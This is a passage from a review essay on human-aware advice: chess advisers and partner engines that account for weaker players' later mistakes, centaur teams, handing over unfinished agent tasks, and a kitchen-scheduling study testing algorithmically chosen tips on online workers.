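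In an April 2026 preprint, Narayanan and colleagues presented these simulations as confirming that the human-aware move is the optimal strategy when only one intervention is allowed. In the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* version, they report the same figures but claim only that the human-aware move does better once the adviser has decided to step in at a given position.

### When the adviser keeps helping

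Suppose a player can launch an attack that wins if they find three precise moves in a row and loses otherwise, or make a quiet move with an expected score of 0.4. A player who finds each precise move half the time will succeed with the attack 12.5% of the time, so the quiet move is better. Now suppose the adviser will supply half of the later moves, chosen at random. The chance of getting each move right rises to 75%, and the attack succeeds 42% of the time. The attack is now the better choice, but its Q^H, which leaves out future help, is still 0.125.

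Accounting for the adviser's future help is difficult because the calculation is circular. A move's value depends on when the adviser will step in later, and the adviser decides when to step in by comparing the values of moves. A computer can solve the whole problem at once on the small grid that Chen and colleagues used for Flappy Bird, but chess has far too many positions for that.

Narayanan and colleagues therefore kept Q^H as an approximation and had the adviser step in whenever the expected gain exceeded a threshold. They ran 2,560 full games from the starting position for each combination of adviser, threshold and rating, with the model of human play making all the other moves.

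The human-aware adviser won more games than Stockfish at every rating when help was rare, but fewer when help was frequent. It kept its lead until it was making about half of the moves for players rated 800, but only up to about 5% of the moves, or two in a forty-move game, for players rated 2400. The paper's claim that the method beats the alternatives with budgets of up to 50% of the moves is therefore true only for the weakest players. The averages have standard errors of up to one percentage point, so these thresholds are approximate.

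The reversal is easiest to understand when the adviser makes every move. Stockfish's assumption of optimal play afterwards is then nearly true, while the human-aware adviser still chooses moves as if the player will make the later ones. At lower budgets, Q^H is still calculated as if the player makes all the later moves, so it becomes less accurate for the actual game with each additional intervention.

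The three-move attack also suggests why strong players reach the crossing point so much sooner. A player who finds each precise move 70% of the time succeeds in 34% of attempts without help, which is still worse than the quiet move. But the attack becomes the better choice once the adviser supplies about 12% of the moves, compared with about 47% for a player who finds each move half the time. At 2400, the human-aware adviser's lead over Stockfish is also so small that slight errors in its predictions could erase it.

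The threshold rule is a heuristic, as the journal version states. An adviser that estimated how much more help was coming might do better than both of these, particularly at medium budgets, but Narayanan and colleagues didn't build one.

When it made about 5% of the moves, the human-aware adviser often stepped in for players rated 800 in positions where the enemy king was badly exposed. Such positions were almost 19 percentage points more common among its interventions than among the other positions. At 1200 the difference was 7 points, and at 2400 an exposed enemy king was no longer among the ten features that differed most. This may be because weak players build attacks they can't finish, whereas strong players can deliver checkmate without help.

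### Twenty club players

Narayanan and colleagues then tested the recommendations on 20 players, whom they recruited through local chess clubs. They converted the players' various online ratings to a common scale. Seven were rated between 800 and 1600, six between 1600 and 2000, and seven between 2000 and 2400.

With random positions, the differences between advisers would have been too small to detect without tens of thousands of games. So the researchers picked 100 positions, 20 at each of the five ratings, in which the model predicted that the human-aware move would do at least 20 percentage points better than both Stockfish's move and the player's usual choice. Each participant played from 30 of these positions, taken from the two sets closest to their rating. Ten games started after Stockfish's move, ten after the human-aware move, and ten after a human move. Participants played against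 the model of human play, with three minutes for the rest of each game plus two seconds per move.

| Participants' rating | Predicted lead of the human-aware move over Stockfish's | Result in 600 games |
|---|---|---|
| 800–1600 | at least 20 points | lead of more than 35 points |
| 1600–2000 | at least 20 points | significant lead |
| 2000–2400 | at least 20 points | no difference |

Below 2000, the human-aware move also did significantly better than the human move (p < 0.001 for both comparisons).

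Choosing positions in this way doesn't make the test unfair, because the choice depended on the model's predictions and the results came from new games by real people. If the predictions had been noise, the lead would have disappeared. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the engine's best move is, in some positions, a bad one to recommend to an ordinary club player.

Such positions may be uncommon. In the simulations, players rated 2400 did an average of 0.3 points worse with Stockfish's move than with the human-aware move. If Stockfish's move was never the better of the two, at most 1.5% of positions could have a gap of 20 points or more. The same calculation for players rated 800, using a gap of 2.5 points, gives at most one position in eight. A club player who asked for advice at random moments would usually lose little by getting Stockfish's move.

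Narayanan and colleagues suggest that their simulations overestimated how well low-rated players would do after Stockfish's moves, because the alternative moves led by over 35 points rather than the predicted 20. But 20 points was the minimum for including a position, so the average prediction must have been higher. The lowest-rated group also played only about 70 games with each kind of move, so the gap has a margin of error of roughly 16 points. The weaker players may have done just as the simulations predicted.

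The top group also played about 70 games with each kind of move. A real gap of ten points could easily have gone unnoticed in that sample, but a gap of 20 points or more would probably have shown up, so the model seems to have been wrong about these players. The selection may be one reason, because real gaps of 20 points are rare among strong players, and when the model predicts one, it is more likely to be wrong.

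Another reason may be that strong players escape trouble by calculating, which a model of typical moves doesn't capture. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) gave an extra network both Maia-3's predictions and an engine's analysis of the candidate moves. This reduced a standard measure of prediction error by about 4% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 22% for players above 3000. The analysis helped most in positions where Maia-3's top prediction fails tactically and the human player avoids it. The participants in the chess-club experiment were much weaker, so this result is only suggestive for them.

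For weaker players, the danger may be the opposite. *Otter* reports that models of human play systematically underpredict blunders, because serious mistakes are infrequent and have little influence on training. If so, a simulated beginner will get through a difficult position more often than a real one. The effect could be small in Narayanan and colleagues' simulations, though, because their model chose moves at random according to the predicted probabilities and so sometimes made unlikely mistakes.

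The recommended move was already on the board, so the participants hadn't thought about it beforehand and got no explanation of its purpose. A player who chooses an attack usually has some idea of how to continue it. Stockfish's moves might have led to better results if they had come with a short explanation of the plan. The participants also played their 30 games in about an hour, at two minutes each, and slower games would have given them more chance to find difficult moves.

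A person who asks for advice may also want to become a better player. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that steering people towards the best immediate result may keep them away from positions they could learn from. The experiment measured only the result of each game, so it doesn't show which adviser would have taught the players more.

### The opponent's mistakes

Stockfish assumes best play by both sides. *Giraffe* (2015), which describes another chess engine, explains that almost all engines assume a perfect opponent because it is risky to count on mistakes. The human-aware adviser doesn't assume best play from either side, since its predictions come from games in which both players make mistakes. A move can therefore get a high prediction because it makes the rest of the game easier for the player or harder for the opponent.

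Suppose a move sets a trap that gives the player an expected score of 0.2 if the opponent finds the right reply and 0.8 otherwise. If the opponent finds it 30% of the time, the trap is worth 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62. A solid alternative is worth 0.55. The human-aware adviser will recommend the trap, and Stockfish, which scores moves against the best reply, will recommend the solid move. The trap is better by 0.07, but this advantage comes from the opponent's mistakes and has nothing to do with the player's own later mistakes.

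In an MDP, the opponent's replies are part of the environment. An adviser could predict those replies accurately, including mistakes, and still assume that the player will act optimally against them. It might well recommend the trap too. Comparing it with the human-aware adviser would isolate the effect of assuming optimal continuation. Narayanan and colleagues compared the human-aware adviser with Stockfish, which makes different assumptions about both players, so part of the lead they measured may come from better predictions of the opponent.

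In the experiment with club players, the opponent was the same model of human play that the researchers had used to predict the results, so any part of the predicted lead that relied on the opponent's mistakes should have appeared at every rating. No lead appeared among the highest-rated players, which is indirect evidence that the predictions for them relied mainly on mistakes that the model expected from the player but the real players avoided. A lead did appear in the weaker groups, but the experiment can't show whether it came from the opponent's mistakes or the player's own.

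A designer could separate traps from moves that make the player's own task easier by changing the two players' ratings independently in simulation. Monroe and colleagues built Maia-3 to take both ratings as inputs, so it can predict how a player rated 800 would do against an opponent rated 2400. Traps should lose much of their value against the stronger opponent, while the other moves should keep more of theirs. However, real games between such unequal players are rare. Of the 117 million games used to train *Otter*, only about 24,000 paired a player rated below 1100 with one rated 2000 or more.

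## Chess: a strong engine that must share the game with a weak player

The club players in the last experiment received one move and then played on alone. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade et al., 2024) studied a strong chess engine and a weak player who share one side of the board for the whole game. Because control keeps passing between them, the engine can't plan as if either one will make all the later moves.

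### Two ways to share a game

In one format, a coin flip before each move determines whether the strong or the weak partner plays it. This is Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model of partial adherence with θ = 0.5 and the weak partner's usual play as the baseline, so their equation gives the value of a position to the team if we treat the opponents' replies as part of the environment. With the coin, the engine doesn't have to work out when it will step in next, which was a difficulty for Narayanan and colleagues.

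The three-move attack in the previous section, for example, succeeded 42% of the time with half the moves supplied at random. A quiet move with an expected score of 0.6 would be better, but an engine that evaluates moves as if it will play the whole game itself would attack.

The other format is a popular variant called hand and brain. The engine (the "brain") names a type of piece, such as a knight, and its weaker partner (the "hand") chooses a move with a piece of that type. This narrows the partner's options, but the partner can still choose a bad move with the named piece. Suppose the best move on the board is a knight move worth 0.9, but the partner would find it only 40% of the time and would otherwise play a knight move worth 0.3. Naming the knight is then worth 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. If any rook move the partner might make is worth 0.6, the engine should name the rook.

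The weak partner was Maia 1100, a network that McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained to imitate human players rated about 1100. Each adapted engine teamed up with one copy of Maia 1100 against Leela and another copy. Leela is superhuman and chooses moves as if play will continue at its own level. Because the weak partners were identical, a score above 50% of the points meant that the adapted engine helped its team more than Leela helped the other.

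### Three adapted engines

Leela chooses a move by searching a tree of possible continuations. Its neural network suggests moves to consider and estimates who is winning. One of the adapted engines builds its tree from Maia's predictions instead, so the tree is full of moves that weak players tend to make. This accounts for the weak partners' habits, but it probably underrates the two strong engines, which make about half the moves.

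Another engine looks two moves ahead and averages over who will make them. After its candidate move, either Leela or Leela's partner replies for the opposing team. Then its own team moves, with the player again chosen by coin flip. The four combinations of players are equally likely, and within each the engine weights the weak players' moves by their probability. It chooses the candidate with the best average. This is roughly Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's equation, cut off after two moves, so the engine can miss problems further ahead.

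Hamade and colleagues trained the last engine with reinforcement learning, adjusting it according to the results of games in which it shared control with a weak partner. Moves that left the partner in difficulty lost more games, so the engine learned to play them less often without anyone having to specify which mistakes the partner makes.

### Good partners that are bad at chess

The adapted engines scored up to 66.5% in the coin-flip format and about 60% in hand and brain. When the same engines played Leela without partners on either side, they scored between 0.5% and 14%.

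Under the usual chess rating formula, an engine that scores 14% against Leela is about 315 rating points weaker, and one that scores 0.5% is about 920 points weaker. In the mixed teams, a score of 66.5% corresponds to a lead of about 120 points, and 60% to about 70.

Leela's strength probably counted for so little because Maia 1100 was making half the moves. Leela plays more accurately than the adapted engines, but a single blunder by either Maia can outweigh many of the small gains from that accuracy, so the team whose engine manages the blunders better will tend to win.

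These results are close to a best case, because at least two of the engines modeled their partner with the same program that played the partner's moves. No adviser of real people has that advantage. The simulations of Narayanan and colleagues had the same weakness.

### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

An adapted engine can gain in two ways. It can *help* its partner, by choosing moves after which the partner goes wrong less than it would have after Leela's choice, or *trick* the opposing team's weak player, by choosing moves after which that player goes wrong more. Hamade and colleagues separated the two effects by examining play move by move, and they also tested engines that pursued only one aim. The engine that only tricked scored 62.5%, and the one that only helped scored 57%.

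More of the gain therefore came from tricking, possibly because the opponents move next. A trap can work at once, whereas the engine's partner moves only after a reply that the engine has to predict. The two gains, 12.5 and 7 points, add up to more than the 16.5 points by which the best engine beat the Leela team. This would be expected if the move that sets the best trap is sometimes not the one that makes the partner's task easiest.

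Like the trap in the previous section, tricking depends on the opponent's mistakes. A cook or a patient has no opponent to trick, so the 57% figure is more relevant to advice in general. It corresponds to a lead of about 50 rating points. Narayanan and colleagues gave no separate figure for helping in their comparison with Stockfish.

### Partners the engine was not built for

An engine adapted to Maia 1100 might not suit other players. Hamade and colleagues also tried the adaptation with models of 23 individual players, each trained to imitate one person. The median score was 53.3%, and 18 of the 23 results were significant wins over the Leela team. It is encouraging that the advantage held in most cases, because real players differ from one another and from the average that Maia 1100 represents. The median advantage was small, though, equivalent to a lead of only about 23 rating points.

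The adaptation failed with a partner that was as strong as Maia 1100 but had a different style. A rating measures the overall effect of a player's mistakes on their results, and players with the same rating can make quite different mistakes. If one partner overlooks long bishop moves and another pushes pawns too early, an engine that has learned to compensate for the first habit does not compensate for the second.

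So an adviser can't calculate Q^H from a person's skill level alone. Narayanan and colleagues' adviser was given only a rating but still did well with weaker club players, presumably because people with similar ratings make many of the same mistakes. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's terms, the two partners have the same adherence level but different baselines.

### When a manager decides whose move to play

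*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) replaces the coin with a manager, a program that picks one of the partners' suggestions when they disagree about a move. A "centaur" is a team of a person and a chess program. Centaurs consistently won a series of tournaments between 2005 and 2008, although the programs of the time were already stronger than any human. In the paper's simulation, a Maia network that imitates players rated 1900 stands in for the human. Its partner is a Leela network that doesn't search and is nearly as strong.

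One manager was a strong version of Stockfish, which scored both suggestions and chose the higher-scoring one. Shoresh and Loewenstein point out that Stockfish calculates these scores as if it would play the rest of the game alone, when Maia and Leela will actually play it.

The other manager learned from the team's own results. Whenever Maia and Leela disagreed in a training game, the researchers played the game out from each suggestion, with the current manager settling any later disagreements. They trained a new manager on the outcomes and repeated the process. In each round, a move's value depends on how this team plays after it under the current manager. This is a practical way around the circular calculation that arises when an adviser's future help depends on its own future choices.

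| Player or manager | Score over 1,000 games |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35.2% |
| Maia alone | 40.0% |
| Team, expert manager with the shallowest search | 47.8% |
| Team, expert manager at its best | 50.1% |
| Team, manager trained on the team's results | 54.4% |

The opponent in all these games was a weak version of Stockfish. At its deepest setting, the expert would have scored 94.2% against that opponent playing its own moves. As a manager, it gained little from searching more deeply, because the extra search examined a continuation that would not be played. The trained manager did better without seeing the two suggestions. It used only the position to estimate which partner was likely to handle it well.

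The trained manager faced the same opponent in training and in the test, so some of its lead may come from having learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses. It also left plenty of room for improvement, since a manager that could simulate the opponent and both partners scored 79.9%.

The result changed when Shoresh and Loewenstein made the teams lopsided by pairing the same Maia with increasingly strong versions of Leela. They raised the opponent's level to match. With a moderately stronger Leela, the trained manager's team still beat Leela alone, but by a smaller margin than the expert's team did. With the strongest versions, neither team was better than Leela alone.

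This is compatible with the large gains from adaptation that Hamade and colleagues found in extremely lopsided teams, because the two setups differ in who controls the game. A manager can leave almost every decision to the stronger partner, which makes it reasonable to assume strong play afterwards. In Hamade and colleagues' teams, a coin gives the weak partner half the moves, whatever a manager would prefer.

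The two studies also judged success by different standards. Shoresh and Loewenstein asked whether a team could beat the better of its members playing alone. Hamade and colleagues asked only which engine makes the better partner. Leela on its own would presumably easily beat any team that had to let Maia 1100 make half its moves. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, warns against confusing the two standards, because help can improve a person's results and still leave the team weaker than the machine alone.

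### Handing over an unfinished task

In chess, a handover happens between moves, so the new player takes over a legal position with no action half done. AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer can be interrupted at worse moments, such as partway through an action. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interruption, in which the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the user continues the task directly. Whether either works depends partly on what happens to actions that are under way or have just finished. The agent might abort at once or complete the current step, and the user may need a safe way to undo what it has done.

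According to *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), rules for returning control to a person must also account for uncertainty about what the agent's tools will do, whether an action can be undone, and whether the person is available.

The logic of the coin-flip games also applies to an agent that is reorganising a company's files and has moved half of them to a new structure. This half-finished state is nearly as good as the completed job if the agent is sure to finish, but it could be worse than the original mess if an employee may have to take over. An agent that might lose control at any step should value each intermediate state partly by what the person could do with it. It may do better to move one complete folder at a time, even if that takes longer.

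### Partners who are people

Every partner in Hamade and colleagues' experiments was a program, as was every member of Shoresh and Loewenstein's teams. This matters because Maia 1100 plays the same way however strange its partner's last move looked, and a person might not.

In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had 21 members of a chess club play hand and brain with a version of Maia set to a rating of 1500. The participants' ratings ranged from 400 to 2200. Before every move they chose whether to name the piece or make the move, and each played one game against a computer opponent close to their own level. They won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4.

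Some participants reasoned about their partner's mistakes much as the adapted engines do. One preferred to name the piece in order to "limit the amount of moves that the AI could screw up in". Another called this role "double thinking", because it meant choosing a piece and predicting what the program would do with it. This participant gave up the role when time was short.

The participants also changed their behaviour as they learned about their partner. One lost a knight because of an early move by the program and spent the rest of the game trying to restrict the program. Another became convinced that the program was playing badly on purpose. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated their trust in the program 3 on average and the team's cohesion 2.4. These reactions could be a problem for an engine that chooses odd-looking moves to suit its partner. If the partner mistakes such a move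 for a blunder and stops cooperating, the engine's prediction of what comes next will be wrong.

Participants switched roles on 405 of 1,167 moves, and they played worse after switching. Nargund and colleagues excluded games that were already decided and found that, by Stockfish's evaluation, the move after a switch lost an average of 0.79 pawns, compared with 0.60 when the player kept the same role. Switching may disrupt a player's thinking, or players may switch when they are already confused. Their gaze wandered more over the board before a switch, which fits the second explanation, though the positions were not measurably more critical.

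No group in this experiment had Leela or an adapted engine as a partner, so the experiment does not show which of the two people would do better with. That comparison looks feasible, since the Maia project's public website, Maia Chess' *platform v0*, already offers hand and brain.

Studies of other games provide direct evidence that adapting to human partners improves team results. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes an agent that infers its partner's strategy during play. In its study, which collected data from 119 people, teams with this agent scored significantly higher than teams with either of two other agents. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that its agent earned 22% to 47% more joint reward with people than an earlier method did. But the comparison agents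 in both studies had also been trained for teamwork. Neither study included an agent that plays as if its partner were perfect, as Leela does in the chess experiments.

People's preferences among engines may not match the engines' results with other programs either. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports a study in which 241 people played with several AI teammates. The agents that scored best with other programs were not necessarily the ones people liked playing with.

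## Scheduling tips in a kitchen game

The club players in the chess experiment saw each position only once, so they couldn't try a recommended move again and follow it up better. People who repeat a task can learn what to do after taking advice, and predictions based on their past behaviour will then be too pessimistic. The main evidence that this happens comes from *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning*, which Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Wichinpong Park Sinchaisri published in *Management Science* in 2026. More than 2,000 online workers played a game where they ran a virtual kitchen, and most of them saw a one-line tip on the screen.

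### The game

The player assigns jobs to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, who have to make four burgers in as few time steps as possible. Each burger needs chopping, then cooking, then plating, and the workers differ in speed:

| Worker | Chopping | Cooking | Plating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 step | 4 steps | 6 steps |
| Sous-chef | 2 steps | 8 steps | 2 steps |
| Server | 3 steps | 12 steps | 1 step |

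When a worker is free but bad at all the available jobs, the player can assign the worker to one anyway or leave them idle until a better one comes up. Nothing in the game is random, but players don't find out how long a worker takes to do a job until they assign it.

In the normal version, people play three rounds with all three workers. In the disrupted version, they play two such rounds and then four without the chef. The best possible finish is 20 steps with a full staff and 34 without the chef. (The durations in the table would allow faster finishes, so the game must have delays that they leave out.)

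With a full staff, the server should never cook, even when a burger is waiting. But without the chef, the server has to cook two of the four burgers, each of which takes 12 steps. This is hard to discover, especially for players who have just learned to keep the server away from the grill.

A tip is a single rule of the form "if the state meets some condition, take a certain action". The algorithm's original rules referred to a particular burger, job and worker, which was too much detail for players to absorb. Bastani and colleagues therefore merged rules about the same worker and job into phrases such as "server should cook twice". Players in pilot studies couldn't follow combinations of tips either, so each player got one tip at a time. That tip settled only a few of the decisions in a round, and the player had to work out the rest.

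### Scoring a tip

To choose the tips, the researchers recorded 183 people playing the normal version and 172 playing the disrupted one, all without tips. They used these records to estimate how much each candidate tip would help, because testing every one on new players would have cost too much.

The estimate starts from the fact that the total number of steps a player loses exactly equals the sum of the steps lost at each decision. If a player without a chef finishes in 38 steps when 34 was possible at the start, the decisions that made the best possible finish later added four steps in total, and the rest left it unchanged. Someone who knows the optimal policy can use the record to find the decisions that caused the delays.

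The same accounting works for any MDP:

J(optimal policy) − J(person's policy) = E[ sum over all steps of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) ]

J is the expected total reward, and V\*(s) is the value of state s if every later step is optimal. The expectation is over the states this person reaches and the actions they take there. Each term is the reward the person gives up by taking one action, calculated as if they would act optimally afterwards. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) proved the version the kitchen study uses in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) traces the identity to Kakade and Langford (2002).

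The identity uses Q\*, but it is exact even for a terrible player because each later mistake has its own term in the sum. The sum has to cover the states the player actually reaches.

This is a problem for a new tip. The gain from the tip is the person's total loss without it minus their total loss with it. Nobody has played with the tip yet, so there is no record of the states they would reach. Bastani and colleagues assume that people would reach roughly the same states as before. The estimated gain is then

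E[ sum over the recorded states of Q\*(s, action with the tip) − Q\*(s, person's own action) ]

and the algorithm picks the tip with the highest estimate.

Weighting decisions by Q\* is much better than counting how often a person departs from the optimal policy. In an example from the 2018 paper, one policy almost always matches the optimal one but earns nothing because its few departures are disastrous, while another departs often and earns nearly the maximum.

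### The errors that the estimate leaves out

The choice is again between option A, worth 1 if the person gets the next step right and 0 otherwise, and option B, worth 0.7 whatever they do next. This person gets the next step right 40% of the time and, without advice, always chooses B. The tip is to choose A.

| | Loss at first step | Loss at second step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tip | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
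| With the tip, as estimated | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| With the tip, in fact | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The estimate uses second-step losses from the recorded states, which all follow option B, where the person can't make a mistake. It therefore predicts a gain of 0.3, but the tip will lead to a loss of 0.3. The 0.6 difference is the person's expected loss from mistakes after choosing A.

Better records wouldn't correct the estimate. If the person had chosen between A and B by tossing a coin, the records would include plenty of mistakes after A. But the estimate assumes the person reaches the states after A equally often with and without the tip, so the mistakes would cancel out. It would predict a gain of 0.15, when the person would actually lose 0.15.

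Bastani and colleagues defend the approximation by reporting that, in practice, the states people visited didn't shift substantially. This supports the approximation less than it seems to, because the estimate can have the wrong sign however small the shift is. Suppose the person who always chooses B follows the tip only one time in a hundred. The states they visit will barely change, but the estimated effect is also tiny, a gain of 0.003, and the true effect is a loss of 0.003.

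*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) also substitutes old states for new ones, in a method for training AI systems. The substitution is safe there for small changes because the method scores each action by its value under the current policy instead of the optimal one, so the error shrinks faster than the change. For a human player, the value under the current policy is Q^H, which would give the correct answer in this example, 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3. An adviser can therefore use Q\* if it knows which states people will reach with the tip, or use the old states if it knows Q^H and the tip changes little. Using Q\* with the old states leaves out the errors people make later.

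The researchers warn that even if a worker follows an optimal tip perfectly, "the overall performance could degrade because the worker subsequently makes poor decisions". They treat whether this happens as an empirical question.

### What happened in the kitchen

The main experiment had 1,317 participants in the normal version and 1,011 in the disrupted one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group got no tip, another got the algorithm's tip, and a third got the tip that earlier players had most often chosen from a list as the most helpful for newcomers. The fourth got a "frequency tip", based on how often players' actions differed from the optimal policy but not on how much those differences mattered.

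In the disrupted version, these conditions applied only after the chef had left. Everyone saw "chef should never plate" during the first two rounds. The average times in the final round come from Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, in *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*:

| Condition | Tip, normal version | Steps | Tip, disrupted version | Steps |
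|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tip | – | 23.86 | – | 37.82 |
| Algorithm's tip | Chef should never plate | 22.99 | Server should cook twice | 37.14 |
| Players' tip | Strategically leave some workers idle | 24.06 | Server should cook once | 37.62 |
| Frequency tip | Chef should chop once | 24.04 | Sous-chef should plate twice | 38.37 |

The algorithm's tip did significantly better than every alternative in both versions. In the normal version, 35% of those who saw it finished in the optimal 20 steps in the last round, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups. In the disrupted version, 19% finished in the optimal 34 steps, compared with less than 1% in every other group.

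The average gain in the disrupted version seems to have come from this minority. If 19% of the group finished in 34 steps and the whole group averaged 37.14, the other 81% must have averaged about 37.9, which is no better than the group without a tip. The tip may still have helped that 81%, since the players who found the optimum were probably the strongest to begin with.

The algorithm also overestimated the gains. It predicted that its tips would save the average player 2.1 steps in the normal version and 1.8 in the disrupted one, but the actual savings were 0.9 and 0.7. (The article's main text gives an average of 22.5 steps for the algorithm's tip in the normal version, which would make the first saving 1.4.) The prediction assumes that everyone follows the tip and makes no further mistakes, so it isn't surprising that it was too high. We can't tell from these averages how much of the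 shortfall came from ignored advice and how much from later errors.

One weakness of the experiment is that only 1,011 of the 1,965 people who started the disrupted version remained in the analysis. The researchers had set the exclusion rules in advance, but one rule excluded anyone who failed to finish within 45 steps, so the results may leave out some people whom a tip had badly confused.

### A correct tip that made people slower

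In the disrupted version, people who saw the frequency tip took 0.55 steps longer than those who saw no tip. Judging by the spread implied by the paper's other comparisons, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In the normal version, people who saw the players' tip and people who saw the frequency tip both took about 0.2 steps longer than those who saw no tip, but differences that small could easily be noise.

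The harm from the tip "Sous-chef should plate twice" is surprising because the tip is part of the optimal policy. Bastani and colleagues think people struggled to fit it into the rest of their plan. Plating comes late in a round, when little is left to rearrange, and the tip didn't address the bottleneck, which was cooking.

The speeds in the table may explain how the plating tip could do damage. The server plates twice as fast as the sous-chef, so it makes sense for the sous-chef to plate only when the server is busy. In the optimal plan, the server is cooking a second burger. A player who follows the tip but still keeps the server away from the grill takes the sous-chef, the better cook of the two, off cooking to do a job the server does faster. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's five-state example has the same structure, in which combining part of a good plan with the person's usual habits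 is worse than the habits alone.

The algorithm that scores tips by Q\* didn't choose this tip, so the result isn't evidence against the algorithm's choices. The result does show, with real people, that an optimal recommendation can leave its recipients worse off.

### Getting people to follow the tip

People followed the players' tip more often than the algorithm's, especially in the disrupted version. But the players' tip mostly described what people would have done anyway. Players without a tip had the server cook once about as often as players who were advised to.

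The algorithm's tip, "Server should cook twice", struck many people as wrong because the server cooks so slowly. One player ignored the tip at first, tried it after running into trouble, and "came out ahead". Another tried it in two separate rounds, did badly both times and gave up. The share of players following the tip more than doubled over the four rounds without the chef.

In a follow-up experiment with 1,496 new participants, Bastani and colleagues tried to raise compliance. Everyone played the disrupted version. For the first two rounds without the chef, one group received the maximum bonus for having the server cook twice, however long the round took. A second group read that most of the best players had followed the tip, and a third got both the bonus and the message. A fourth group started with "server should cook once" as an intermediate step, but this didn't meaningfully raise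 compliance by the end.

In the final round, compliance was 18 percentage points higher with payment than in a group that saw only the tip, 13 points higher with payment and the message, and 8 points higher with the message alone. The payments had stopped two rounds earlier, so the habit lasted. But payment saved only 0.4 steps, payment with the message saved 0.01, and the message alone made no significant difference to the number of steps. The researchers take this as a sign that following the tip isn't enough unless people also learn the rest of the optimal policy.

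The data don't support that conclusion very strongly. If following the tip saves the average player 1.8 steps, as the algorithm predicted, 18 percentage points of extra compliance should save only about 0.3 steps, and 13 points about 0.2. The measured savings have standard errors of around 0.2 steps, so they are consistent with the extra compliance saving as many steps as the algorithm predicted, and mostly also with it saving none.

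### Building on the tip

The researchers also looked at decisions that the tip didn't mention. They checked how often players in each group acted in line with tips they hadn't seen, and with "server should chop once", a rule from the optimal policy that nobody had been shown.

Players who got the tip "server should cook twice" increasingly had the sous-chef plate twice and the server chop once. Players who got the frequency tip followed it but didn't pick up the other parts of the optimal policy. Those who got the players' tip, or no tip, usually had the server cook once and didn't discover the rest of the policy. Bastani and colleagues conclude that people combined the algorithm's tip with their own experience to find strategies that went beyond the tip.

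Part of this may have required little insight. A server who cooks two burgers is busy for at least 24 steps, which leaves most of the chopping and some of the plating to the sous-chef. The tip may therefore have led people into situations where the right decision was the obvious one. This would still be good advice, since it makes the person's later decisions better, but it is different from teaching people something that they could use elsewhere. (The researchers also point out that players with the algorithm's tip moved away from having the server cook once. That has to happen when more of them have the server cook twice.)

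The change over time is better evidence of learning. These are the average steps in the four rounds without the chef:

| Condition | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tip | 38.73 | 38.21 | 38.17 | 37.82 |
| Players' tip | 38.26 | 37.85 | 37.62 | 37.62 |
| Algorithm's tip | 38.19 | 37.77 | 37.25 | 37.14 |

In the first two rounds, people given the algorithm's tip did about equally well as people given the players' more modest one. Over the next two rounds, those with the algorithm's tip improved by another 0.63 steps, and those with the players' tip by only 0.23. People without a tip took three rounds to match the first-round performance of those with the algorithm's tip. But they improved by 0.9 steps from the first round to the last, compared with 1.05 for those with the algorithm's tip, so most of the learning came from practice.

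### Does learning answer the objection?

Narayanan and colleagues, whose chess adviser scores moves by how a human would play afterwards, criticise the kitchen study for ignoring how people's mistakes affect the value of an action. They are right about the scoring method. Options A and B show that it can recommend an action that will reliably make someone worse off.

However, scoring tips by how people actually continue can undervalue a tip that people would learn to use. Q^H comes from past behaviour, and fewer than 1% of the players without a tip finished in 34 steps even in their last round. Their records contain hardly any examples of someone having the server cook twice and then handling the rest of the round well. An adviser that relied on these records might have rejected the best tip in the experiment because people had not yet learned to use it. Nobody has tested this, since no group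 got a tip chosen by Q^H.

A person who faces a decision only once needs advice that works with their present habits. If they will face it many times, advice that is harder to follow may serve them better, even if the first attempts go badly, provided that they can withstand those failures and see what went wrong. The kitchen game is unusually favourable to learning because, unlike a patient choosing a treatment, players finish a round in a few minutes, face no randomness, and can immediately try again in an identical kitchen.

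An adviser using Q^H could also allow for learning by predicting how a person will continue after several attempts with the tip. This would need records of people learning from similar advice, which are much rarer than records of people doing the task.

Whether people learn from advice also depends on how they get it. Hamsa and Osbert Bastani later worked with Stefanos Poulidis on a study of more than 200 chess students in a 12-week training programme, described in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. All the students got automatic tips at key moments, and a randomly chosen group could also ask for help whenever they wanted. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*, students with help on demand improved by 30%, compared with 64% for those who got only the automatic tips. Both groups got tips, so the comparison doesn't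 show how much they would have learned without any.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people who asked an AI assistant for help did worse once it was no longer available. Some may have asked because they were already struggling. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) cites earlier work in which unrestricted access to a chatbot improved people's results while they had it but lowered them afterwards. Help designed to keep people thinking for themselves avoided much of this harm.

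A one-line kitchen tip resembles that second kind of help, because it leaves most of the decisions to the player. But the tip stayed on the screen until the last round, so the experiment didn't measure how well people would have played if it had been removed.

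## Aircraft collision warnings and how pilots respond

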